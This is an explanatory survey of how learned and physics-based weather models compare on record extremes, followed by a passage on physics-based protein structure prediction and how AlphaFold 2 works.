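In *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?*, Biegert, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared forecasts for 2022 from HRES, Pangu-Weather, GraphCast and Aurora. They used versions of the learned models that start from ECMWF's operational analysis, and scored all four models against that analysis. On record days HRES generally had the lowest error again. The table gives their rates as counts per 100 records that occurred, pooled over lead times from one to ten days. A hit is a record that the model forecast at the right place and time, and a false alarm is a forecast record that didn't happen.

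| Model | Heat: hits | Heat: false alarms | Cold: hits | Cold: false alarms | Wind: hits | Wind: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HRES | 53 | 99 | 51 | 43 | 38 | 62 |
| GraphCast | 30 | 30 | 30 | 18 | 9 | 19 |
| Aurora | 27 | 11 | 35 | 10 | 10 | 6 |
| Pangu-Weather | 18 | 18 | 6 | 4 | 4 | 14 |

HRES was biased towards extremes for heat, forecasting about 152 records for every 100 that occurred, and nearly two thirds of those forecasts were wrong. It forecast about as many cold and wind records as occurred, so a general bias towards extremes can't explain its lower errors on those records, although the pooled counts could hide a bias at particular lead times.

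Measuring how much information a forecast carries requires removing both its bias and its blurring. Biegert, Allen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events*, do this by turning each single forecast into a set of probabilities. Suppose the temperature at some place passes 38 °C a third of the times that GraphCast forecasts 36 °C there. A forecast of 36 °C then becomes a one-in-three chance of passing 38 °C. The method fits these probabilities separately for each model, place and lead time, with the single constraint that a higher forecast can never imply lower temperatures.

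After this correction, GraphCast beat HRES on records in 2020 for every variable and lead time tested, with ERA5 as the reference and a coarse grid of 1.5°. In the 2022 comparison, which used a finer grid and ECMWF's own analysis, HRES was best at short lead times but not consistently ahead at longer ones. The correction uses the same data for fitting and scoring, so it shows how well a forecaster could do with each model under ideal conditions. When Biegert and colleagues fitted it on earlier years for HRES and Pangu-Weather, the ranking mostly held for the hottest and coldest 1% of cases, but performance fell further below the ideal at more extreme thresholds.

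HRES thus seems to contain some extra information in the first days of a forecast, when its advantage on records was also largest. Wessel and colleagues report another sign that it differs from a typical member of the physics ensemble, ENS. On heat records in 2022, HRES was warmer than the ENS average more than 80% of the time, whereas a typical member would be warmer about half the time. HRES still had a finer grid than ENS that year, so it could represent warm valleys that ENS smoothed over. The analysis used to check the forecasts came from the same 9 km code, which probably also helped HRES.

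At longer lead times, HRES had no clear advantage in information, but it still had the lowest error on cold and wind records. The learned models may therefore have forecast less than the true average on those days. The replies don't establish whether the training loss or a failure to extrapolate is the cause.

### Scores that count false alarms

A score can concentrate on extremes without ignoring false alarms. The *threshold-weighted squared error* depends on how far the forecast $x$ and the outcome $y$ are from a threshold $t$, here the record:

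| Case | Penalty |
|---|---|
| Hit | $(x-y)^2$ |
| Miss | $(y-t)^2$ |
| False alarm | $(x-t)^2 + 2(x-t)(t-y)$ |
| No record, none forecast | 0 |

In the example, the average forecast of 32 °C has a penalty of 4 on record days and none on other days, or 0.8 overall. The random draw scores 6.4 overall and the forecast of 40 °C scores 28.8, so the score sensibly ranks the average forecast best and the 40 °C forecast worst. Biegert and colleagues found that HRES did worst on this score at longer lead times for heat, cold and wind. False alarms made up 65–86% of its total penalty, while misses generally made up most of the learned models' penalty.

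The threshold-weighted squared error also weights some errors more heavily than others. If the record is 38 °C, a forecast of 36 °C on a day that reaches 40 °C gets a penalty of 4, while a forecast of 40 °C on a day that reaches 36 °C gets a penalty of 12. The false alarm is thus penalized three times as much as the miss, although a city preparing for a heatwave may consider the miss worse. The average forecast of 32 °C also gets the same penalty as a forecast of 30 °C, because both are below the record. Someone who acts on a single forecast and fears misses above all could reasonably prefer HRES, which caught 53 of every 100 heat records to GraphCast's 30. A GraphCast user could catch more records by also issuing warnings when its forecast comes close to the record, but would then raise more false alarms.

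### Ensembles on record days

An ensemble avoids much of this difficulty, because it can give a record a 20% chance instead of having to predict it or not. One can score those chances with a version of the CRPS that counts only the part of the distribution beyond the record:

$$\text{twCRPS}_t = \int_{t}^{\infty}\big(F(x) - \mathbf{1}\{x \ge y\}\big)^2\,dx$$

In the example, a forecast that gives 40 °C its correct 20% chance scores 1.28 on record days and 0.08 on other days, for an average of 0.32. A flat forecast of 32 °C averages 0.4, a random draw averages 0.64, and always forecasting 40 °C averages 1.6. The forecaster who states the true chances now does best, with the lowest average score.

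Wessel and colleagues compared ENS forecasts over land for 2022 with those of WeatherNext 2 and an operational version of GenCast. They also corrected ENS with EMOS, fitted to forecasts from 2018 and 2019. The table shows the reduction in CRPS for all temperatures three days ahead. It also shows the reduction in the Brier score for heat records. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast chance of a record and the outcome, counted as 1 if a record occurred and 0 if not. The last column gives the share of heat records that were hotter than every ensemble member, across lead times of up to five days.

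| Ensemble | Lower CRPS than ENS | Lower Brier score than ENS, heat records | Heat records above every member |
|---|---|---|---|
| WeatherNext 2 | 25% | 24% | 9–17% |
| GenCast | 17% | 21% | 11–21% |
| ENS corrected with EMOS | 14% | 14% | 9–16% |
| ENS | | | 39–45% |

For around four in ten heat records, none of the 50 members of the uncorrected ENS gave any warning. On 19 July 2022, for instance, London was hotter than any ENS member had forecast either 36 or 12 hours earlier, while the learned ensembles gave such temperatures a substantial chance.

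These results also help show how much of GenCast's advantage remains once ENS is corrected, which DeepMind's original test left open because it used uncorrected ENS. For temperature in general, correcting ENS with EMOS gave it most of the improvement that GenCast offered, though WeatherNext 2 kept a lead of about 13% over the corrected ensemble. For records, both learned ensembles still had clearly better Brier scores than corrected ENS. EMOS lowered the share of records that exceeded every ensemble member to the learned models' level. It did so partly by making the distribution too wide, so the corrected ensemble predicted about 39% more heat records than occurred.

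Wessel and colleagues tested one variable over one year, and their comparison predates ENS's move to a finer, 9 km grid. Temperature also varies smoothly from place to place, which makes it easier to forecast than rain or wind.

Van Velthoven and colleagues extended the test to cold and wind. They compared four learned ensembles with ENS in 2022, using a coarse grid and records from 1979–2021. Two days ahead, the learned ensembles' threshold-weighted CRPS was 18–34% lower than that of ENS for heat and 34–41% lower for cold. For wind, three of them were 16–19% better, while a small version of GenCast was 29% worse. Most of these differences had shrunk by day ten.

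A stricter test set the threshold above the old record by twice the typical year-to-year variation in that month's extreme. The learned models' advantage on heat grew to 55–62% at two days. This is weaker evidence that they can extrapolate than it seems, because only 28 cases in the year were that hot, and most of the gain came from days when no such heat occurred. ENS had predicted these extremes about eight times too often. On the 28 cases, WeatherNext 2's ordinary CRPS was 18% worse than that of ENS.

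The evidence from extreme cold is better. All four learned ensembles had lower errors than ENS in the 203 cases equally far beyond the old record, and WeatherNext 2's error was about half of ENS's. For wind equally far beyond the record, WeatherNext 2 fell behind ENS at ten days and predicted such winds about five times as often as they occurred.

### Which analysis counts as the truth

All of these tests treat some analysis as the truth, and the choice of analysis matters more for records than for ordinary weather. Wessel and colleagues counted 622,799 heat records in ERA5 for 2022 and 795,818 in ECMWF's operational analysis, but only 317,268 appeared in both. The operational analysis has a much finer grid, and the two differ most over mountains.

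In their main test, Zhang and colleagues identified records in ERA5 and scored the learned models against it, but scored HRES against its own starting states. Those states were slightly less extreme than ERA5 on the selected days, which made HRES's target a little easier. When they used HRES's starting states as the reference for every model, HRES still beat the learned models. Van Velthoven and colleagues repeated the comparison for 2020 with every combination of references. Two days ahead, all three learned models beat HRES on heat and cold records when ERA5 was the reference, but lost to it when HRES's starting states were the reference. For wind, HRES had the lower error on record days regardless of the reference.

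The learned ensembles' scores also depend on the reference data. In Wessel and colleagues' test, they clearly beat ENS when scored against ECMWF's operational analysis, on which Google had fine-tuned them. Against ERA5, their lead was much less consistent, and ENS had a better Brier score for heat records three days ahead.

Weather stations offer a more independent check, although both analyses use their readings. At 5,778 stations, WeatherNext 2's Brier score for heat records was 10% lower than that of uncorrected ENS at 72 hours and 19% lower at 84 hours. About half of the station records exceeded every member of the learned ensembles, compared with 62–63% for ENS. Learned ensembles were therefore probably better at forecasting record heat in 2022, but by a smaller margin than the gridded scores suggest. The claim that physics-based models do better on records is best supported for the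 strength of record winds in single forecasts. Learned models have also forecast winds that were too weak in hurricanes and winter storms.

### Physical consistency

A forecast can get each quantity nearly right and still produce a combination that wouldn't occur in the atmosphere. For example, the temperature of a layer of air determines its thickness, and the slope of the pressure surfaces approximately determines the wind far above the ground. A physics code computes these relations from its equations, while most learned models have to learn them from data.

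Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *ExtremePhysBench*, tested such relations in 820 heatwaves, cold spells, rainstorms and tropical cyclones from 2022 to 2025. They computed 25 quantities from each forecast, such as the transport of moisture into a rainstorm or the warmth of a cyclone's core, and compared them with the same quantities computed from ERA5. An error $E$ becomes a score of

$$100\,e^{-(E/S)^2}$$

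where $S$ is a fixed scale for that quantity. An error equal to the scale scores 37, and an error half as large scores 78.

Six learned models scored between 35.5 and 46.0 overall on the benchmark, while NOAA's physics code, the GFS, scored 26.8. The learned models had an advantage because they started from ERA5 and were scored against it. The GFS score rose to 30.3 when it was scored against its own analyses, but it was still below all six. The GFS was the only physics code tested, because no suitable archive of forecasts from ECMWF's IFS was available.

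The scores measure agreement with ERA5, which isn't the same as obeying physical laws, so a physically sound forecast that puts a heatwave in the wrong place will score badly. During heatwaves, the GFS had the lowest score for the relation between temperature and thickness, although it computes the weather from physical equations. The benchmark therefore shows that learned models reproduce many relations between variables well, but it can't show that they break physical laws less often than the GFS. Its rankings also mostly follow ordinary accuracy. One exception was Tropical Cyclone Meari, for which Pangu-Weather and GraphCast had errors within 10% of each other on all 15 basic quantities but physical structure scores 9.5 points apart.

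*Assessing the physical realism of AI-based weather forecasts* (Karmouche, Magnusson and colleagues, 2026) reports ECMWF's own diagnostics of AIFS forecasts for two Atlantic storms, Éowyn and Amy. AIFS placed both storms and their fronts well, but it underestimated the strongest winds and smoothed the compact rotating cores and the sharp changes across the fronts. The ensemble version, which is trained on the CRPS, was more realistic but still had some of these faults.

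Karmouche and colleagues also split the wind into geostrophic and ageostrophic parts. The *geostrophic* wind is the wind that would exactly balance the force from pressure differences against the effect of the Earth's rotation, so that the first two terms on the right of the IFS momentum equation cancel. The ageostrophic wind is the remainder. It is usually much smaller, but it makes air converge and rise, which produces clouds and rain. The ratio of the two parts differed systematically between learned and physics-based models, especially in stormy parts of the middle latitudes. But AIFS was better at forecasting temperatures near the ground during long spells of settled winter weather, when physics codes have long-standing biases.

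### How small errors grow

Learned models also differ from physics codes in how they respond to tiny changes in the starting state. In a physics code, small disturbances grow fastest at first, through features such as thunderstorms. Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, found that the smallest disturbances grew by orders of magnitude within a day or two in two physics codes. In the learned models they tested, small and large disturbances grew at the same moderate rate. *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* cites 2026 work suggesting that GenCast has a similar weakness, underestimating error growth at very large and very small scales.

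How fast small errors grow strongly affects how predictable the weather appears. If errors of every size doubled every two days, making the starting error a thousand times smaller would keep forecasts equally good for about 20 more days. In the physics codes, most of that gain disappears because small errors grow faster than large ones and soon reach the same size.

Hassanzadeh and colleagues also trained networks to predict the past. Starting from a given day, one network produced useful estimates of the weather up to 6.5 days earlier, while a similar network running forwards gave useful forecasts up to 9.1 days ahead. Physics codes can't do this, because processes that smooth out differences amplify them when time runs backwards. The cooling cup's temperature difference from the room, for example, shrinks to 0.8 times its previous value in each five-minute step, so going backwards multiplies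 any error by 1.25 per step. An error of 0.1 °C grows to almost 9 °C after 20 steps back.

The likely cause is that the training data leave out small, fast processes. Hassanzadeh and colleagues tested this on a simple system of equations with eight large, slow variables coupled to 256 small, fast ones, training identical networks on different selections of the data. A network trained only on the slow variables, at widely spaced times, forecast them well, but its small errors grew too slowly. Errors grew realistically fast in a network trained on every variable at every time step, but its forecasts of the slow variables were about seven times worse.

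Pangu-Weather shows a similar trade-off. It comes as separate networks for different time steps, all trained on the same data. With 24-hour steps, its forecasts stayed useful for 9.3 days. With one-hour steps, the growth of small errors was much closer to that in a physics code, but the forecasts stayed useful for only 2.0 days. The one-hour network runs 24 times as often, so the errors it adds at each step may account for part of the loss. It also produced more fine detail than ERA5 contains, which suggests that some of its rapid error growth was an artefact.

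If this explanation is right, learned models forecast large weather patterns well partly because they represent the average effect of small processes without simulating the errors those processes amplify. A weather service could then reasonably use a learned model for next week's forecast and a physics code to estimate how much better observations would improve that forecast. Hassanzadeh and colleagues caution that physics codes are an imperfect standard for how errors grow in the real atmosphere.

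## How physics-based protein folding works and why it stalled

A program that predicts a protein's structure starts with much less information than a weather code, which takes an estimate of the whole atmosphere and steps it forward in time. The protein program starts with the order of the protein's amino acids and has to find the shape they fold into.

A protein is a chain of *amino acids*, small molecules that come in 20 standard types. Each link in the chain, or *residue*, has the same few backbone atoms, plus a *side chain* that depends on its type. Some side chains carry an electric charge, while others are oily and tend to end up inside the protein, away from water. In a cell the chain usually folds into one compact shape, its *native structure*, which largely determines what the protein can do.

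### Anfinsen's experiment

The biochemist Christian Anfinsen found that the sequence alone can determine the shape. *Studies on the Principles that Govern the Folding of Protein Chains* (Anfinsen, 1972) describes work on ribonuclease, an enzyme of 124 residues whose folded chain has four bridges between pairs of sulphur atoms. Anfinsen's group broke the bridges and unfolded the chain with urea. The eight freed sulphur atoms can pair up in 7 × 5 × 3 × 1 = 105 ways. When the group let the bridges re-form with the urea still present, the product had about 1% of the enzyme's normal activity, roughly what chance pairing would give. When the group then removed the urea and added a chemical that lets bridges break and re-form, the scrambled mixture turned into normal ribonuclease.

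Anfinsen's *thermodynamic hypothesis* is that the native structure, in the protein's normal surroundings, is the one that gives the whole system the lowest free energy. Free energy is

$$G = H - TS$$

where $H$ is essentially the energy of the interactions between atoms, $T$ is the temperature and $S$ is the entropy, which is larger when the system has more possible arrangements. The system includes the water, so a fold can win partly by leaving the surrounding water molecules freer to move.

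Insulin is one exception. Cells cut a piece out of its chain after the chain has folded, and when Anfinsen's group let the hormone's bridges rearrange, it lost its structure. For most small proteins, though, the hypothesis means that a computer can try to predict the structure by using a formula for the energy and searching for the shape that minimises it.

### The energy formula

Quantum mechanics governs the forces between atoms, but quantum calculations are far too slow for a whole protein in water. A *force field* is a simpler formula for the energy as a function of the atoms' positions. A typical one is

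$$E = \sum_{\text{bonds}} k_b (b-b_0)^2 + \sum_{\text{angles}} k_\theta (\theta-\theta_0)^2 + \sum_{\text{torsions}} k_\phi\,[1+\cos(n\phi-\delta)]$$
$$+ \sum_{i<j} \epsilon_{ij}\left[\left(\frac{\sigma_{ij}}{d_{ij}}\right)^{12} - 2\left(\frac{\sigma_{ij}}{d_{ij}}\right)^{6}\right] + \sum_{i<j} \frac{C\,q_i q_j}{d_{ij}}$$

- **Bonds.** Each chemical bond acts as a spring with a natural length $b_0$ and a stiffness $k_b$.
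- **Angles.** The angle between two neighbouring bonds has a preferred value $\theta_0$ in the same way.
- **Torsions.** Twisting the chain around a bond by an angle $\phi$ raises and lowers the energy $n$ times per turn. Each residue has two backbone bonds that twist fairly easily, and these twists account for most of the difference between one fold and another.
- **Van der Waals forces.** Two atoms at a distance $d_{ij}$ attract each other weakly until they touch, at the distance $\sigma_{ij}$, and repel each other strongly if anything pushes them closer.
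- **Charges.** Atoms with charges $q_i$ and $q_j$ attract or repel each other by Coulomb's law, with $C$ a constant.

The last two sums skip atoms that are only a bond or two apart, because the first three terms already cover them.

*The Rosetta all-atom energy function for macromolecular modeling and design* (Alford, Leaver-Fay and colleagues, 2017) gives van der Waals values for a backbone nitrogen and a backbone carbon. The energy of this pair is lowest, at −0.10 kilocalories per mole (kcal/mol), when the atoms are 3.8 ångströms (Å, ten-billionths of a metre) apart. The standard formula gives +0.8 kcal/mol at 3.0 Å and +6.9 at 2.6 Å, so a shift of about one ångström can turn a good contact into a serious clash.

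Each term has a physical meaning, but theory doesn't determine all the numbers or exponents. The sixth-power attraction follows from quantum mechanics, while chemists adopted the twelfth power for repulsion largely because it is easy to compute. A force field has hundreds of parameters, and Baek and Baker note in *Deep learning and protein structure modeling* (2022) that nobody can derive them all together from quantum mechanics. Researchers instead fit them to experiments and quantum calculations on small molecules, and sometimes to data on proteins. The constants in a weather code's convection scheme are similarly fitted, not fully derived from theory.

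### Following every atom

*Molecular dynamics* applies Newton's laws to a force field. The program places the protein among thousands of water molecules. It then calculates the force on each atom from the slope of the energy, moves all the atoms a tiny distance, and repeats the calculation from their new positions. Atoms vibrate so fast that each step can cover only about two femtoseconds (two millionths of a billionth of a second), so simulating one millisecond takes about 500 billion steps.

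The first such simulation of a protein, in 1977, covered about three trillionths of a second and left out the water (Brini, Simmerling and Dill, 2020, *Protein storytelling through physics*). In 1998, Yong Duan and Peter Kollman simulated a 36-residue piece of the protein villin for a full microsecond. That was still too short to follow the whole folding process, because this piece takes 10–100 microseconds to fold, according to *Electronic polarization stabilizes tertiary structure prediction of HP-36*.

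D. E. Shaw Research then built Anton, a supercomputer designed for molecular dynamics. In *How Fast-Folding Proteins Fold* (2011), Lindorff-Larsen, Piana and colleagues used it to simulate 12 proteins of 10 to 80 residues, all with the same force field and with every water molecule included. Individual runs covered between 100 microseconds and a millisecond of simulated time, and together they contained more than 400 folding or unfolding events.

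Researchers measure the error of a predicted structure by laying it over the experimental one and taking the root mean square distance between matching atoms. This error was below 2 Å for eight of the 12 proteins, which is very good given that the central carbon atoms of neighbouring residues are about 3.8 Å apart. The group picked each representative structure by clustering the simulated shapes, without using the experimental structure. But it had chosen proteins that fold unusually fast. One of its original 12, the Engrailed homeodomain, did not stay folded in the simulation, so the group replaced it with a relative of the same overall shape.

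Even some molecular dynamics force fields draw on known protein structures. *Folding of Fourteen Small Proteins with a Residue Specific Force Field* (2014) used one that reproduces how often each type of residue adopts particular twist angles in those structures. Simulations with this force field also folded small proteins, including some from the Anton set.

### Assembling fragments with Rosetta

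Dill (2008) distinguishes predicting a protein's native structure from explaining the route by which it folds. Researchers use molecular dynamics to attempt both. Rosetta, a program from David Baker's group at the University of Washington, predicts only the structure, so it can move the protein chain in ways that no real molecule could.

Rosetta begins by looking up short stretches of the sequence, three or nine residues long, in the Protein Data Bank, the public archive of experimentally determined structures. For each stretch it collects fragments of known structures with similar sequences. Starting from an extended chain, it picks a stretch at random, gives it the twist angles of one of its fragments and computes the change in energy, $\Delta E$. If the energy falls, Rosetta keeps the change. If the energy rises, it keeps the change with probability

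$$P = e^{-\Delta E/T}$$

where $T$ is a setting that works like a temperature. A move that raises the energy by $T$ has a 37% chance of surviving, and one that raises it by $3T$ has a 5% chance. Accepting some bad moves lets the chain escape from shapes that are better than their neighbours but still wrong.

In the first stage, Rosetta represents each side chain as a single "super atom" and uses a simple energy function, which allows a wide search (Meiler Lab, *Rosetta Energy Function*, 2017). The second stage restores all the atoms and makes small adjustments with a more detailed energy function. Users typically run the procedure thousands of times and look for the structures with the lowest energies.

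Rosetta was never pure theory. Its first energy function consisted of statistics from known structures, and its developers added van der Waals and other physical terms later. In the version that Alford and colleagues describe, the total is a weighted sum, and several terms have the form

$$E = -\ln P$$

where $P$ is how often a feature occurs in known structures. If one pair of backbone angles is ten times as common as another, this term is lower by $\ln 10$, or 2.3. Its weight of 0.45 turns that into about 1 kcal/mol. The frequencies come from roughly 581,000 residues in 3,985 protein chains. The hydrogen-bond term also relies on known structures, about 8,000 of them.

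Even the physical terms depend partly on data from proteins. Park, Bradley and colleagues (2016), in *Simultaneous optimization of biomolecular energy function on features from small molecules*, fitted Rosetta's parameters to small-molecule data and protein structures together.

### Simplifying the chain with UNRES

The groups of Harold Scheraga at Cornell University and Adam Liwo at the University of Gdańsk developed UNRES (short for "united residue"), which simulates the motion of a simplified protein chain. Each residue has just two interaction sites, one for its side chain and one for the backbone group that links it to the next residue (Sieradzan, Krupa and colleagues, 2015, *Physics-Based Potentials for the Coupling between Backbone- and Side-Chain-Local Conformational States*). The energy function averages over the missing atoms and the water. Having so few sites makes millisecond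 simulations of large systems possible.

*Modeling protein structures with the coarse-grained UNRES force field*, by Antoniak, Biskupek and colleagues, describes how UNRES searches for structures using *replica-exchange molecular dynamics*. The program simulates many copies of the chain at different temperatures and occasionally swaps copies between them. A copy changes shape easily when hot and settles into a low-energy shape when cold, so one that gets stuck can warm up, rearrange and cool again. The program then groups similar shapes, ranks the groups by how probable they are at a chosen temperature, and rebuilds the missing atoms.

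UNRES is more physics-based than Rosetta because it needs no fragments from known proteins. But its developers originally fitted its side-chain attractions to protein crystal structures and set the weights of its energy terms using proteins of known structure.

| Program | Based on physical theory | Fitted to known protein structures |
|---|---|---|
| All-atom molecular dynamics | Newton's laws and the form of every energy term | Some torsion terms, in some force fields |
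| Rosetta | Van der Waals forces, charges, the cost of removing water from an atom | Fragments, preferred twist angles, hydrogen-bond geometry, many weights |
| UNRES | Laws of motion, averaging over the missing atoms | Side-chain attractions in early versions, weights |

### Levinthal's estimate

All three programs have to search an enormous number of shapes. Cyrus Levinthal raised the problem in a 1969 talk, *How to Fold Graciously*. Zwanzig, Szabo and Bagchi (1992), in *Levinthal's paradox*, give a standard version of the estimate. If each of 100 residues can take three positions, the chain has $3^{100}$, or about $5 \times 10^{47}$, possible shapes. Trying ten trillion of them every second would take

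$$\frac{5 \times 10^{47}}{10^{13}\ \text{per second}} = 5 \times 10^{34}\ \text{seconds} \approx 1.6 \times 10^{27}\ \text{years}$$

which is about $10^{17}$ times the age of the universe. Other assumptions give other figures, and Karplus (1997) arrives at $10^{52}$ years. Yet the 149-residue nuclease that Anfinsen studied refolds in well under a second.

Real proteins don't try shapes at random. In Zwanzig and colleagues' model, each of $N$ bonds along the chain has one correct position and two incorrect ones, and an incorrect position costs an energy $U$. The average time to get every bond right is approximately

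$$\tau \approx \frac{(1+K)^N}{N k_0}, \qquad K = 2e^{-U/kT}$$

Here $k_0$ is the rate at which correct bonds become incorrect, and $kT$ measures the energy of random thermal motion, about 0.6 kcal/mol at room temperature. With no energy penalty, $K$ is 2, and for 100 bonds the numerator is Levinthal's $3^{100}$. With a penalty of $2kT$, $K$ falls to 0.27 and the numerator becomes $1.27^{100}$, or about $2.5 \times 10^{10}$. If an incorrect bond corrects itself about a billion times a second, the chain folds in about one second. A penalty of $3kT$ reduces the time to about a microsecond.

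The model is deliberately crude, since it rewards each correct bond regardless of the state of the rest of the chain. But there is evidence that parts of real proteins favour their native shape early in folding. Anfinsen's group estimated that a loose fragment of the nuclease is in its native form about 0.02% of the time, far more often than it would be by chance. In the Anton simulations, pieces of native structure also briefly formed and broke up in the unfolded chain, and those that formed most readily tended to appear first during folding.

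Molecular dynamics copies this process directly, but it has to compute every vibration along the way. At ten microseconds of simulated motion a day, roughly Anton's speed for a small protein, simulating a protein that folds in one second would take more than 270 years. Rosetta skips the vibrations and uses its fragments to determine which local shapes to favour. With 25 fragments for each of 11 stretches of nine residues, a 99-residue chain has about $2 \times 10^{15}$ combinations, far fewer than $3^{100}$. But a list of fragments can lack the right one, and good local shapes still have to fit together across the whole protein.

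### Energy errors and search errors

A prediction can fail because the program never tries the right shape, or because its energy function ranks a wrong shape above the right one. When researchers know the native structure, they can tell which happened by letting the program make small adjustments to that structure, then comparing its energy with the energies of the shapes the program found. If the native structure has the lowest energy, the search failed. If a wrong shape has a lower energy, the energy function is wrong.

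In 2005 Philip Bradley, Kira Misura and David Baker reported in *Science* that search appeared to be the main bottleneck for Rosetta, even for small proteins. But when the Engrailed homeodomain was simulated on Anton, its native structure was not stable, which points to an energy error rather than a search problem. Lindorff-Larsen and colleagues also suspected a small fault in the force field because the three proteins with the largest errors were all three-helix bundles, although differences between simulated and experimental conditions may have contributed.

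Energy functions have to be extremely accurate because proteins are only marginally stable. The native state is typically about 10 kcal/mol lower in free energy than the unfolded state. For a protein of 100 residues, that is 0.1 kcal/mol per residue, about the energy of the single contact between nitrogen and carbon described earlier. If a force field had independent errors of 1 kcal/mol for each residue, the total error would typically be $\sqrt{100} \times 1 = 10$ kcal/mol, as large as the free energy difference between the two states. In practice, some errors affect both states equally and cancel out.

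In one example of such an error, Alford and colleagues used Rosetta to calculate how changing one residue would affect a short chain's binding to an HIV enzyme. Rosetta predicted that the change would stabilise the pair by 4.95 kcal/mol, but the measured value was 1.11. The predicted direction was correct, and the breakdown by energy term suggested a plausible cause, an oily side chain fitting into an oily pocket. But the error of almost 4 kcal/mol is more than a third of a typical protein's stability.

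Faster computers alone couldn't solve the problem, because a better search can also make energy errors more visible. Suppose a program's energies for wrong shapes are off by random amounts with a typical size of 2 kcal/mol. Among a million such shapes, the one with the most favorable error will look about 10 kcal/mol more stable than it is.

### What the codes could do by 2018

By 2018 the physics-based programs had produced accurate structures for some small proteins, but none could do so reliably for proteins of ordinary size, such as a typical human protein with several hundred residues.

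| Program | Proteins | Error |
|---|---|---|
| All-atom molecular dynamics on Anton, 2011 | 12 fast folders, 10–80 residues | Below 2 Å for eight |
| Rosetta, 2005 | Domains of fewer than 85 residues | Below 1.5 Å in the best cases |
| UNRES in the 2014 round of CASP | One target of 97 residues | 3.8 Å |

Mozolewska (2017) reports the UNRES result. An error of 3.8 Å usually means the overall fold is recognisable but the positions of individual side chains are unreliable. The Anton figures come from proteins whose structures were already known, while UNRES made its prediction blind.

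In the 2018 round of CASP, a physics simulation produced the best submitted prediction for one target, T0958. Brini and colleagues note that the run started from structures supplied by other groups' prediction servers, so the result is better evidence that simulation can refine a rough structure than that it can find one. They judged that physics methods still required a lot of computing, were unreliable across different challenges and were limited to small, simple proteins.

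Rosetta did better on larger proteins when it used evolutionary data. If two residues touch, a mutation in one often accompanies a compensating mutation in the other, so positions that change together across many related sequences are probably close in the fold. Baek and Baker write that adding constraints based on these pairs increased the size and complexity of the structures Rosetta could predict. The constraints narrow the search and can also steer the program away from a wrong shape that its energy function scores better than the right one. Known structures helped another program, UNRES, in the 2020 round of CASP. Its accuracy declined much more slowly with chain length when it used them as templates, which leads Antoniak and colleagues to suggest that information from protein databases helps correct errors in the force field.

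## How AlphaFold predicts structures and how far it beat physics

The evolutionary data that helped Rosetta with larger proteins became the main input to AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's learned model. In the 2020 round of CASP, AlphaFold 2 and the largely physics-based UNRES predicted the same unpublished structures under the same rules. AlphaFold 2 averaged 88 points out of 100, and UNRES averaged 29.

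### Mutations that go together

An energy function needs only the sequence of the protein whose structure it predicts. But most proteins have hundreds or thousands of relatives in other species that fold into nearly the same shape. Their sequences differ because mutations have accumulated, but natural selection has removed most mutations that would disrupt the fold. An *alignment* lists these sequences one above the other, with matching residues in the same column.

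Oxford Protein Informatics Group's *CASP14*, a blog post from the week of the results, gives the example of a negatively charged residue touching a positively charged one. If the first mutates and becomes positive, the two repel each other, and the protein may no longer fold unless the second becomes negative. In the invented alignment below, K (lysine) is positive, E (glutamate) is negative, and the other letters are uncharged amino acids.

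| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protein to predict | G | K | L | A | T | V | E |
| Relative 1 | G | K | L | S | T | V | E |
| Relative 2 | G | E | L | A | T | V | K |
| Relative 3 | G | E | L | S | T | V | K |

Columns 2 and 7 always change together, which suggests that those two residues touch in the folded protein. Column 4 also varies, but independently of column 2. One way to measure this is to score K and A as +1 and E and S as −1, multiply the two columns row by row, and average the results. Columns 2 and 7 give −1, the strongest possible negative link, while columns 2 and 4 give 0.

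Four sequences are far too few for a real prediction. If the two Es and two Ks in column 7 were arranged at random, they would match column 2 this well one time in six. With 30 sequences split evenly, the chance is about one in 155 million. Real related sequences provide weaker evidence than these odds suggest, because two species that separated recently share most of their residues whether or not those residues touch. Links can also be indirect. If residue 2 touches residue 7 and residue 7 touches residue 12, columns 2 and 12 may change together even though those residues are far apart.

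The first AlphaFold, which entered CASP in 2018, used a neural network to predict the distances between residues from a sequence alignment. It then turned those distances into something like an energy function and adjusted the chain to minimise it. Several leading groups had copied this approach by 2020, but DeepMind had by then replaced it with a single network that predicts the positions of the atoms from the alignment.

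### From an alignment to a table of pairs

AlphaFold 2 starts by searching databases for sequences related to the protein's and for known structures that might serve as templates. It then builds two large tables. The *alignment representation* has a list of 256 numbers for every residue in every sequence. The *pair representation* has a list of 128 numbers for every pair of residues, which makes 40,000 lists for a protein of 200 residues. Training determined what these numbers represent, rather than DeepMind assigning them meanings.

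A stack of 48 blocks called the *Evoformer* refines both tables. Each block uses attention, the mechanism in GenCast's transformer, along the rows and columns of the alignment. It then updates every pair of residues $i$ and $j$ from the alignment:

$$z_{ij} \leftarrow z_{ij} + W\Big(\frac{1}{S}\sum_{s} a_{si} \otimes b_{sj}\Big)$$

Here $z_{ij}$ is the list for the pair, $S$ is the number of sequences, and $a_{si}$ and $b_{sj}$ are short lists computed for the two residues in sequence $s$. The symbol $\otimes$ means multiplying every number in one list by every number in the other, and $W$ is a table of trained weights. This is the multiply-and-average calculation from the invented alignment, except that it uses many codes for the amino acids at once, and these are chosen during training.

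Next come the *triangle updates*. In simplified form, one of them is

$$z_{ij} \leftarrow z_{ij} + g_{ij} \odot W'\Big(\sum_{k} a_{ik} \odot b_{jk}\Big)$$

where $a_{ik}$ and $b_{jk}$ now come from the lists for pairs, $\odot$ multiplies matching entries, and $g_{ij}$ contains numbers between 0 and 1 that control how much of the update gets through. The sum runs over every third residue $k$. If $i$ is 5 Å from $k$ and $j$ is 6 Å from $k$, then $i$ and $j$ can't be more than 11 Å apart. The formula doesn't impose that limit, but it gives each pair the information needed to respect it, and training rewards the network for doing so. It can also help with indirect links, because evidence that residues 2 and 12 both touch residue 7 offers another explanation for why columns 2 and 12 change together.

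The pair representation also influences the next block's attention along the alignment, so a tentative estimate of which residues touch can change how the network weighs the sequences.

### From pairs to atoms

The *structure module* treats the backbone of each residue as a rigid triangle. All the triangles start with the same position and orientation. Over eight rounds, the module moves and turns each one, using the pair representation and the triangles' current positions. Neighbouring residues do not have to stay joined during these rounds, so the chain can pass through itself, which no real protein can do. The module also predicts the twist angles of the side chains and places the remaining atoms using standard bond lengths and angles.

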